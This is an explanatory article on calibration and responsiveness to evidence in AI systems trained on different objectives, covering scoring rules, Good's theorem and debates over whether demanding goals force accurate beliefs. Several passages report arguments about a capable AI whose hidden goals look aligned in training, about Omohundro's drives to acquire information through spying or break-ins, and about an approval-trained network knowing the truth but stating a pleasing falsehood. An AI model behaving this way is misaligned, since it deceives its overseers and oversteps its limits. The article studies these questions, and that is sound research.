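# Calibration and Responsiveness to Evidence in AI Systems Trained on Different Objectives

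## Calibration, evidence and training objectives

A forecaster is calibrated when its probabilities match how often events occur, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance do happen. Meteorologists and statisticians developed ways to measure this for weather forecasts, and researchers now apply the same measures to AI systems, especially large language models, the text-producing networks behind chatbots. A network gets its abilities from training, which adjusts its internal numbers to raise or lower one quantity, called the training objective. This can be the error in predicting the next word of a text, the approval of human raters, the number of correct answers or the score in a game.

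Suppose a laboratory trains one copy of a network to predict text and another, identical at the start, to win reward. Will both end up believing what the evidence supports? "Believing" here means assigning a probability that somebody can read off from the network's internals, words or choices. Training on text prediction encourages good probabilities directly, because the training loss is a function of them. Training on reward encourages good actions, and an agent can sometimes act well on bad probabilities, as a person who carries an umbrella every day stays dry whatever they think of the weather.

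### Measuring calibration

Let $p_i$ be the forecaster's probability for event $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. For a language model the event is usually that its own answer to a question is correct. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every value $c$ that it uses,

$$P(y = 1 \mid p = c) = c.$$

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of any single forecast. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) starts from a looser condition, which is that the probabilities over a chosen set of events add up to the number of those events that occur, $\sum p_i = \sum y_i$. On this definition, a forecaster can be calibrated on one set of events and not on another. Calibrated probabilities then give the number of events that will happen, but not which ones.

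Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the condition into a number. The analyst sorts $N$ forecasts into $M$ bins of similar confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of its events that occurred, and averages the gaps, weighting by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is perfect, but the score can change with the number of bins used to group answers by confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several ways of reading confidence from five small Qwen2.5 models. On the same 842 questions, one of their measures had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10.

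The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between probability and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

It belongs to a family called proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write $S(P,Q)$ for the expected reward of a forecaster who reports the distribution $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$. The rule is proper if $S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$ for all $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. Under a strictly proper rule the honest report is the only best report. The Brier score is a penalty, so the inequality flips, but it passes. A forecaster who believes $q$ and reports $p$ expects to pay

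$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. The plain absolute error $|p - y|$ looks just as sensible and fails the test. Someone who believes in a 30% chance of rain expects an absolute error of 0.42 from saying 30% and only 0.30 from saying 0%, so the rule pays for false certainty. Log loss, $-\ln p$ where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, is strictly proper, and it is the loss that language models minimise when they learn to predict text.

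One more measure looks only at order. The AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen event that occurred had a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}),$$

with ties counting half. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that halves all its confidences keeps exactly the same AUROC, however badly this wrecks its calibration.

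### Three rain forecasters

If it rains on 30 of 100 days, a base-rate forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of $(30 \times 0.7^2 + 70 \times 0.3^2)/100 = 0.21$. A second forecaster looks at the sky first. She says 80% on 30 cloudy mornings, and it rains on 24 of them. She says about 8.6% on the other 70, and it rains on 6. She is equally calibrated, but her Brier score is about 0.10. A third, overconfident forecaster sees the same clouds but predicts rain with certainty on cloudy mornings and rules it out on the rest, and he is wrong on 12 days.

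| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: always 30% | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cloud-watcher: 80% or 8.6% | 0 | 0.103 | 0.107 | 0.86 |
| Bluffer: 100% or 0% | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.86 |

By ECE the base-rate forecaster beats the bluffer. Anyone deciding whether to hang out the washing would usually do better with the bluffer.

What the base-rate forecaster lacks is resolution, the power to separate days that turn out wet from days that turn out dry. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, a forecaster uses $K$ distinct values $P_k$, each $n_k$ times, the event follows $o_k$ of those times, and $\bar{o}$ is its overall frequency:

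$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}\Bigl(\tfrac{o_k}{n_k} - P_k\Bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}\Bigl(\tfrac{o_k}{n_k} - \bar{o}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The reliability term is calibration error, so smaller is better despite the name. The sum is $0 - 0.107 + 0.21$ for the cloud-watcher and $0.017 - 0.107 + 0.21$ for the bluffer. Siegert interprets reliability as the amount the forecaster's score would fall if each stated value were replaced with the frequency that actually follows it. The bluffer could match the cloud-watcher by saying 80% and 8.6%. Relabelling can't help the base-rate forecaster, who always states the same value.

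Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score, including log loss as well as squared error, can be decomposed into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The decomposition needs forecast values that recur. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that if no two probabilities are equal, resolution and uncertainty cancel and the reliability term equals the whole score. In practice, forecasts therefore still have to be grouped into bins.

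Brier scores from different tests are also hard to compare, because the uncertainty term depends on the questions and not on the forecaster. Someone who guesses blindly on four-choice questions and reports 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875, which is better than the base-rate forecaster's 0.21, even though the guesser knows no more. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.1875 as the baseline that a language model has to beat on its test.

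### Responding to evidence

The base-rate forecaster does not use the evidence he has from the clouds. His probabilities for the 30 days with cloudy mornings add up to 9 rainy days, but it rains on 24. In Höltgen's terms, he is calibrated on the full hundred days but far from calibrated on those 30.

Evidence-responsiveness means changing a probability in the direction and by the amount that new evidence warrants. Bayes' rule fixes the amount. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

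$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

The probability of rain is 0.30 before the forecaster looks out of the window. Clouds appear on 24 of the 30 wet days (0.80) and on 6 of the 70 dry ones (0.086), so on 30% of all mornings. Seeing clouds therefore raises the probability to $0.80 \times 0.30 / 0.30 = 0.80$, which is the cloud-watcher's forecast. The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of rain start at 3 to 7, and clouds are about 9.3 times as common on wet days as on dry ones, so multiplying gives odds of 4 to 1. A forecaster who went from 30% to 45% on seeing the clouds would have updated in the right direction but much too little.

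A forecaster can also update correctly on evidence and still be miscalibrated. One who starts with a mistaken 60% probability of rain and applies Bayes' rule without error will say 93% on cloudy mornings, when it rains 80% of the time, and 25% on clear mornings, when it rains 8.6% of the time. The forecaster adjusts the odds by the right factor each time, but both forecasts are too high because the starting probability was too high.

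Testing responsiveness in a language model requires a task where the correct probability is known. Answers to ordinary quiz questions are simply right or wrong, so they can show calibration over hundreds of items but not what the confidence on a given item should have been. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used US life tables to build a test called LifeEval. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It then guesses the age at death and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The tables provide the true probability for every combination, so experimenters can compute how much the model's confidence should change when they change the age or the margin. The models' confidence changed too little. At the one-year margin it averaged 34%, while the true probability was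 about 10%.

Evidence usually arrives in a stream, and the world changes while it arrives. An agent's belief state is the probability distribution over hidden facts that follows from everything the agent has observed so far. If $b(s)$ is the current probability of hidden state $s$, and the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, the new belief state is

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

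The sum adjusts the old belief for how the world may have changed, and the factor in front applies Bayes' rule to the new observation. Suppose the hidden fact is whether a rain front lies over the region, and clouds are as good a sign of a front as they were of rain. The agent's current belief that a front is present is 80%. If a front is present today, it remains tomorrow with probability 0.6, and if none is present, one arrives with probability 0.2. The forecast for tomorrow is therefore $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.52$. If tomorrow morning is clear, the belief drops to about 19%. An agent that keeps this one number can discard its record of past skies without losing any information about the front. The belief state is a standard, however, and a particular network is not guaranteed to compute it.

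### What training pays for

Language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives the standard form. The model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a text $s$ the probability $p_\theta(s) = \prod_t p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$, and training minimises the average of $-\log p_\theta(s)$ over a huge collection of text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to $-\log p_\theta(s)$; if it gave 0.01, the token adds 4.6. A model with only this training is called a base model, and any later training is called post-training.

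Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, usually comes next. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. The loss is still log loss on tokens, but the training text is now a few kinds of well-behaved answer instead of text from across the internet. The model now predicts how a helpful writer would reply, and such writers seldom assign probabilities to several possible answers.

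Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a perfect one. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one older model answered "Jacob Zuma" and GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source; the rater preferred GPT-4's reply. From many such choices developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$, on the assumption that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability

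$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of one point in reward means a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. The language model, written $\pi$, then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the second term charges it for drifting away from the model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that it started from. Log loss enters this procedure once, as a score for predictions about raters. The language model's own claims about the world get no such score. Truth counts to the extent that raters notice it and like it. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

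In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the rater. It checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against a reference, or runs the code, and returns 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is not. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents this as a defence against models that learn to exploit a flawed reward model. The expected reward is the probability of a correct answer. In the basic version of the objective, the reward for a given answer is the same whether the model hedged or expressed certainty. RLVR also works only where a checker exists, which excludes tone, safety and most advice.

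Reward in an environment is the oldest and most general of these objectives. The agent observes a state $x_t$, takes an action $y_t$, collects a reward, and finds itself in a new state that depends partly on what it did. It learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(x_t, y_t)\Bigr],$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1; at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of one now. Chatbot training often cuts this down to a single step, as Liu and colleagues explain, by treating every prompt as a fresh and unrelated problem. In a game or a robot's workplace the steps hang together, part of the state is hidden, and an early misjudgement can cost the agent much later. That is where belief states might start to pay for themselves.

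### The objective is only one of the things that vary

When a base model and the chatbot made from it differ in calibration, the difference may not come from the change of objective alone, because the training data can change too. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage, dataset and checkpoint of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. The reasoning version was then trained with imitation, DPO and RLVR, each on its own dataset, so the data changed every time the objective did. The later base-model data also deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model was trained on more than plain text.

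Most developers disclose far less. Ettinger and colleagues warn that hidden overlap between training data and test questions can make a meaningless reward look as effective as a correct one. They therefore also trained a variant by RLVR directly from the base model, on prompts from which they had removed overlap with the earlier training text. To isolate the objective in another way, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports training one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by imitation, by DPO and by reinforcement learning on identical data. This isolates the objective much better than comparing a base model with a chatbot, although the starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning.

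Architecture also imposes limits. A network with no memory of earlier observations cannot keep a belief state, whatever its reward, and a forecaster with no access to observations can at best match the base rate. Results also depend on how the same trained network is queried. On ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, the Brier score of OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing under a stated scoring rule. If all three formats measured the same quantity, they should have ranked the questions in roughly the same order, but the rank correlations between them were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07.

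### Where to read a model's confidence

"Confidence" can refer to more than one signal from a model. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) ask every calibration study to state which signal it tests, because a model can be well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in another.

Internal confidence lies in the network's output probabilities or its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. An experimenter can read the probability of the token "B" in a multiple-choice question, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the answer will be right. When the answer is a free sentence, experimenters often sample it ten times and count how often the samples agree, which estimates the model's output distribution without reading the probabilities directly. Stated confidence is what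 the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, and for many commercial systems it is the only kind available. Experimenters must infer acted-on confidence from a choice the model makes, such as answering or declining to answer.

A penalty for errors makes the choice informative. In the set-up of Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$, and abstaining earns 0. A model with confidence $c$ expects $c - (1-c)\lambda$ from answering, so it should answer only if

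$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

At a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. It rises to 91% at $\lambda = 10$ and 99% at $\lambda = 100$. The tested models kept answering almost every question at every penalty, even when their stated confidence was well below the threshold.

Models' internal and stated confidence also differ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two across 30 openly available models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 on individual questions. In the data of Ghosh and colleagues, on 842 questions with every signal present, stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068), but half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Stated confidence had stayed close to the models' overall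 success rate, like the rain forecaster who says 30% every morning. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to larger models. But ECE can favour the weaker signal in models of any size because of how it is calculated.

Stated confidence may be a better guide to whether a model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence before telling them that they could either commit to the answer or withdraw it. Kumaran then subtracted the AUROC for predicting correctness from the AUROC for predicting whether the model would commit or withdraw. The median difference over eight combinations of model and test was +0.13 for confidence stated on a labelled scale,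 compared with +0.02 for the calibrated probabilities of the answer tokens.

This is compatible with the finding of Wang and colleagues that stated confidence and action are disconnected, because the two experiments varied different things. Kumaran compared questions at constant stakes and found that low stated confidence went with withdrawal. Wang and colleagues raised the stakes, and the models failed to raise their threshold for answering. A person who declines the questions they feel least sure about, but declines no more of them when the fine goes up a hundredfold, would produce both results. So a model's choices can reveal how it ranks its answers without showing that it weighs its probability of being right against the stakes.

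### Four views

Theorists and experimenters have given four broad answers to the question of the two networks. The first is that any sufficiently demanding goal forces an agent to form accurate beliefs, because an agent that misjudges an uncertain world cannot keep succeeding in it. The second attributes calibration to the loss function and expects it only where training uses a proper scoring rule. The third, which is specific to language models, is that post-training changes a model's outputs but not the beliefs it formed while learning to predict text. The fourth and most sceptical is that a model has no beliefs independent of how someone questions it, so prompts, probes and wagers each produce an answer, but none reveals an underlying belief.

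## The view that any demanding goal forces accurate beliefs

On the view that any demanding goal forces accurate beliefs, agents with different goals need the same accurate beliefs about almost everything. A robot that delivers parcels and a robot that steals them, for example, need the same street map. A wrong turn hinders either robot, so, the argument goes, training that rewards arrival will also remove errors from the map.

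Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known statement of the argument in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI hosts. The essay lists reasons why people might fail to control a very capable AI, and accurate beliefs come into it as bad news. Yudkowsky expects such a system to understand the world well whether or not it wants anything good. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes, and he thinks nothing comparable happens to a wrong goal. The argument takes up items 21 and 22 of his list and has five steps:

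1. The environment is one particular way. Questions about what it is like, how to find out more and which outputs would change it have a single answer, or a narrow family of answers.
2. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and a system with a faulty way of forming beliefs keeps making them.
3. Wrong predictions raise the loss, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to lower the loss, changes whatever produced them.
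4. The repair fits in easily with everything else the network has learned to predict.
5. A fairly simple core structure explains why complicated cognitive machinery works at all. A network that training has pushed far enough will find this structure and use it on problems it never met in training.

Yudkowsky thinks the environment favors accurate beliefs, but he sees nothing in it that picks out one of the many self-consistent goals. A network can have a goal that makes it behave well on every training case but would make it behave badly elsewhere, and this won't raise its training loss. His example is human evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced a species that flies to the Moon and uses contraception. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, treats this asymmetry between beliefs and goals as one of the central technical challenges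 of AI safety.

In the third step, Yudkowsky attributes the corrections to "predictive losses". A network trained on text certainly has these, but one trained only to win a game or to please raters may not. Without them, the argument works only if wrong beliefs lead to worse actions and worse actions lead to less reward.

### From winning to believing

The argument that demanding goals force accurate beliefs is older than modern language models. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, or "drives", unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, gives the reasoning. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. He then appeals to the expected utility theorem from economics,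 which he takes to show that an agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities, which it updates by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, others can exploit it by getting it to give up resources for nothing it values.

An agent that assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one of the tickets will pay out, so the agent has spent $1.20 to receive $1.

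An agent can be immune to bets that guarantee a loss and still be badly calibrated. For example, an agent that gives rain a 90% chance and no rain a 10% chance has consistent probabilities, so no bookmaker can construct a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. If it rains on only 30% of days, the agent will still lose money on average. The Dutch book theorem supports only consistency among beliefs, so the case for accurate beliefs has to rest on those average losses.

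Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes what an agent would do to avoid false beliefs. In his example, a robot built to win at chess would seek money for chess books and tutors. He expects systems in general to gather information through trade, spying, break-ins or better sensors, and to try to repair any irrationality of their own.

A real system would not necessarily make the repairs. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, grants that an agent which violates the theorem can predictably lose assets, but objects that this does not by itself drive an AI to become rational. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), Omohundro argues that some of the pressure comes from designers. Whoever builds a missile-defence system will want it to act as rationally as possible, because lives depend on it. Training is another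 source of pressure, and it can act before the network has any goals.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, provided the agent will use it properly. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and finds a forerunner in 1931 work by Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician. Frank Ramsey had a version in the 1920s, in a note published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

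An agent must choose one of several acts $A_j$ without knowing which of the hypotheses $H_i$ is true. If $H_i$ is true, act $A_j$ is worth $u_{ij}$ to it. Choosing now, it takes the act with the highest expected value:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

Suppose it can first make a free observation with possible results $E_k$. After seeing $E_k$ it will hold the probabilities $P(H_i \mid E_k)$ and choose the act that is best under them. Looking first is therefore worth

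$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $P(E_k)\,P(H_i \mid E_k) = P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)$. Write

$$g(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

for what act $j$ contributes under result $k$. Under every hypothesis the probabilities of the results add up to one, so adding $g(j,k)$ over all the results gives back the plain expected value of act $j$. The two quantities become

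$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_k \max_j g(j,k), \qquad V_{\text{now}} = \max_j \sum_k g(j,k).$$

Let $j^*$ be the best act without looking. For every result $k$, $\max_j g(j,k) \ge g(j^*,k)$, and adding these inequalities gives $V_{\text{look}} \ge V_{\text{now}}$.

An informed agent can always do what it would have done without the information, and sometimes it can do better. The two values are equal only when the same act is best whatever the result. The proof does not depend on which outcomes have high utilities $u_{ij}$, so it suits a view about any goal.

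Suppose there are two equally likely states, A and B, and a signal that points to the actual state 80% of the time. One agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the actual state and 0 otherwise. Without the signal, either guess has an expected reward of 0.5. If the signal points to A, the probability of A rises to $0.8 \times 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8$, so the agent names A, for an expected reward of 0.8. The same holds for B. A second agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the wrong state and 0 otherwise, and a third gets 1 whichever state it names.

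| Agent earns 1 for | What it names when the signal points to A | Expected payoff without signal | Expected payoff with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the state | A | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Mismatching the state | B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Any answer | Either | 1 | 1 |

The matcher and the mismatcher have opposite goals, but both benefit from assigning A an 80% probability. The third agent has no reason to look at the signal, so it may believe anything.

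### How much accuracy a goal pays for

Even the matcher doesn't need the exact figure of 80%. If it took the signal to be 55% or 99% reliable, it would name the same states and earn the same 0.8, because it only needs to identify the more likely state.

Varied stakes change this. Suppose that before each guess somebody offers the agent a sure payment $s$ instead of the chance to win 1, and that $s$ varies evenly between 0 and 1 from round to round. The agent believes that its guess is right with probability $p$, and it is actually right with frequency $q$. It turns down the sure payment whenever $s < p$, so on average it earns

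$$\int_0^p q\,ds + \int_p^1 s\,ds = pq + \frac{1-p^2}{2},$$

which is $(p-q)^2/2$ less than it would earn with $p = q$. When $q$ is 0.8, believing 99% costs it about 0.018 a round, and believing 55% costs it about 0.031. The shortfall is exactly half the extra penalty that a forecaster would pay under the Brier score. An agent that cares only about its winnings can thus face the same incentive as a forecaster under a proper scoring rule. This gives "demanding" a fairly precise meaning: a goal demands calibration to the extent that it presents the agent with choices that turn on *how* likely something is. A hard task may present very few of them.

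### Where the theorem fails

The algebra is correct, but it depends on several conditions, most of which Skyrms states in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that the evidence must be free. If the signal costs more than 0.3, the matcher should guess without it. According to Bayesian lore, as the philosopher Wheeler describes it, every apparent exception to the theorem involves a hidden cost of learning. For a neural network, that cost can be capacity, because processing evidence takes up part of the network even when the evidence is already in the input.

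Looking must also not change the facts. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after a free look at the plot summary.

The agent has to be certain that it will use the evidence well. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst available act. In the matching game, this agent gets 0.2, but it would have gotten 0.5 by guessing blindly.

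Blurred observation causes a stranger failure, in which looking makes a belief less accurate. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, describes an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, and a viewer who can place the hand only to within one step. If it points to 53, a glance tells her that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she now gives "even" a probability of two thirds, and she is wrong. Wherever the hand points, a glance misleads her in the same way. Suppose that a bet on odd and a bet on even each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. She would sensibly buy neither without looking, but once she looks, she always buys the losing bet. The case requires that she cannot tell exactly what evidence she has received, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible.

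The limitation that matters most for calibration is that the theorem calculates the expected payoff from the agent's own probabilities. As Ahmed and Salow note, a free tip can still mislead. If the matcher believes its signal is right 80% of the time and it is really right 30% of the time, the matcher expects an average payoff of 0.8 and gets 0.3. Hosiasson did prove that a better-informed bettor actually wins at least as much, but Torsell shows that she had to assume the bettor was calibrated, meaning that the bettor's probabilities equal the real frequencies.

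Training can supply what the theorem leaves out, because it rewards actual results. An optimiser that compares the 0.3 from following the signal with the 0.5 from blind guessing will push the network to stop relying on the signal, or to choose the opposite of what it indicates and score 0.7.

### Errors that cost nothing

One objection to this view draws on Omohundro's own lecture, in which he said that economics and evolution can correct only mistakes that competitors are currently exploiting. He expected a self-improving AI to go further and look for all its possible weaknesses, as long as the search did not take too many resources. Gradient descent is closer to evolution, because it responds to errors that raise the loss on the training data. A belief that never affects the loss can be wildly false.

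Defenders of the view reply that a network does not learn each fact by a separate method. A fault in reasoning that spoils its chemistry will probably spoil its economics too, so training that corrects the errors that hurt performance also corrects the others. Yudkowsky's simple core structure is supposed to provide this link between domains. His main evidence for it is that humans, whom evolution shaped for an ancestral environment, could reach the Moon. But that is evidence of competence rather than calibration, and humans are notoriously overconfident.

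The reply is much more convincing for skill at inference than for exact degrees of confidence. Overconfidence can enter at the last step, when a system converts its ranking of answers into a numerical confidence. The bluffer among the three rain forecasters read the clouds as well as the cloud-watcher did but overstated its confidence. If reward depends only on which answer a network ranks first, training can improve the network's reasoning without correcting that last step.

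Yudkowsky points out that human raters make systematic errors, and that the explanation that best predicts their ratings includes those errors. A network trained for approval therefore does better with accurate beliefs about its raters, which could include knowing when a falsehood will please them. The view that any demanding goal forces accurate beliefs is about what a network believes, so it is compatible with a network that knows the truth and states something else.

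### Can training hit back at values?

Critics in forum discussions of MIRI's argument reject its contrast between beliefs and goals. They argue that reality affects a network during training only through the loss, and that developers can write a loss that penalizes bad behaviour as heavily as bad predictions. If half of the training examples reward good behaviour, they say, bad behaviour raises the loss as much as ignorance does.

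A defender of MIRI's position replied with the example of an AI whose makers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. The AI actually wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that making diamond is the best way to get the chance. In training it acts just like an AI that wants diamond, so nothing selects against it. The defender added that skill at one Atari game helps with others, but no amount of skill makes a system care about diamond. The defender also argued that acquiring half of a goal creates no pressure to acquire the rest. The critics disputed this last point. They said that feedback gets finer as learning goes on, so a model that had learned never to lie would next be corrected in the cases where lying is right.

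The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued the reverse of MIRI's claim, that alignment may generalise further than capabilities. He reasons that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, and that a model can learn what people value from the many discussions of it in human writing. Someone who agrees with MIRI can accept that a model will *understand* human values, which are facts about the world like any others, and still doubt that it will adopt them.

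The critics assume that reality affects a network only through its loss, and for calibration this assumption matters more than who is right about values. If it is true, the correction of false beliefs also depends on the loss. Part of the asymmetry between beliefs and values remains, because different tasks share one world. A network trained on a thousand tasks gets a thousand overlapping checks on the same facts, whereas its trainers have to devise every check on its values themselves. This is a good reason to expect broadly trained networks to agree about facts that matter to many tasks, but the argument is much weaker for a network trained on only one game.

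### Predictions for different objectives

Proponents of this view, like nearly everyone else, expect training on text prediction to produce good calibration. They disagree with others about training on reward. They expect a network that earns reward in a partly hidden environment to keep track of the hidden facts that affect that reward, about as precisely as its choices require. The theorems on competent agents are attempts to state this claim exactly.

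On this view, a network rewarded for verified answers should be good at judging which approach to a problem is likely to succeed, since that is how it reaches the answer. But unless a wrong answer earns less than a blank, guessing is never worse than abstaining, so without such a penalty the view gives no reason to expect the network's stated confidence to be accurate. A network trained on human approval should form accurate beliefs about its raters, and about the world wherever they check.

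The view also predicts that as tasks become broader and their stakes more varied, the probabilities that guide a network's actions will become more accurate, whatever its objective. The language models that Wang and colleagues tested fit this prediction poorly, because they kept answering almost everything whatever the penalty. A supporter can reply that training had seldom penalized those models more for a wrong answer than for a blank one. That may well be true, but it means that broad competence alone had not taught them to weigh their confidence against the stakes.

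## The view that calibration comes from the loss function

On this view, a model is calibrated where it was trained with a proper scoring rule, and no other objective guarantees calibration. Base models are trained with log loss, which is strictly proper, so their probabilities should match observed frequencies. Objectives based on human approval, verified answers or game scores reward what a model does but don't score the probabilities behind its choices. A model trained on reward may still be calibrated, but something about its task would have to explain why.

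The standard argument for this view starts from the fact that log loss is lowest, on average, for a model that gives every outcome its true probability. True probabilities are calibrated, so a model that minimises log loss must be calibrated. But no real network learns the true probabilities of anything as complicated as text, and the argument doesn't cover models that only approximate them.

Such models can be badly calibrated even when training finds the best one of its kind. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. In its example, half the cases are negative and spread evenly between −3 and 1 on some measurement $x$. The other half are positive and spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the groups overlap, from −1 to 1, the true probability of a positive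 is 50%. The fitted curve can't stay flat there because it has to climb from near 0 on the left to near 1 on the right. At $x = 0.5$ it gives about 67%. Logistic regression could have produced a constant forecast of 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the sloping curve has a lower log loss.

### No easy gains left

Błasiok and colleagues replaced the requirement of true probabilities with the much weaker condition that no fixed rule for relabelling a finished model's outputs, changing each probability $v$ to $\kappa(v)$, lowers its expected loss. A model meets this condition if and only if it is perfectly calibrated. When a calibrated model gives 70%, the event happens 70% of the time, and under a proper scoring rule no other number does better on those cases. A miscalibrated model can always lower its expected loss by replacing each probability it gives with how often the event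 happens in those cases. A model can meet the condition while knowing very little, since relabelling would not improve the score of the rain forecaster who says 30% every morning.

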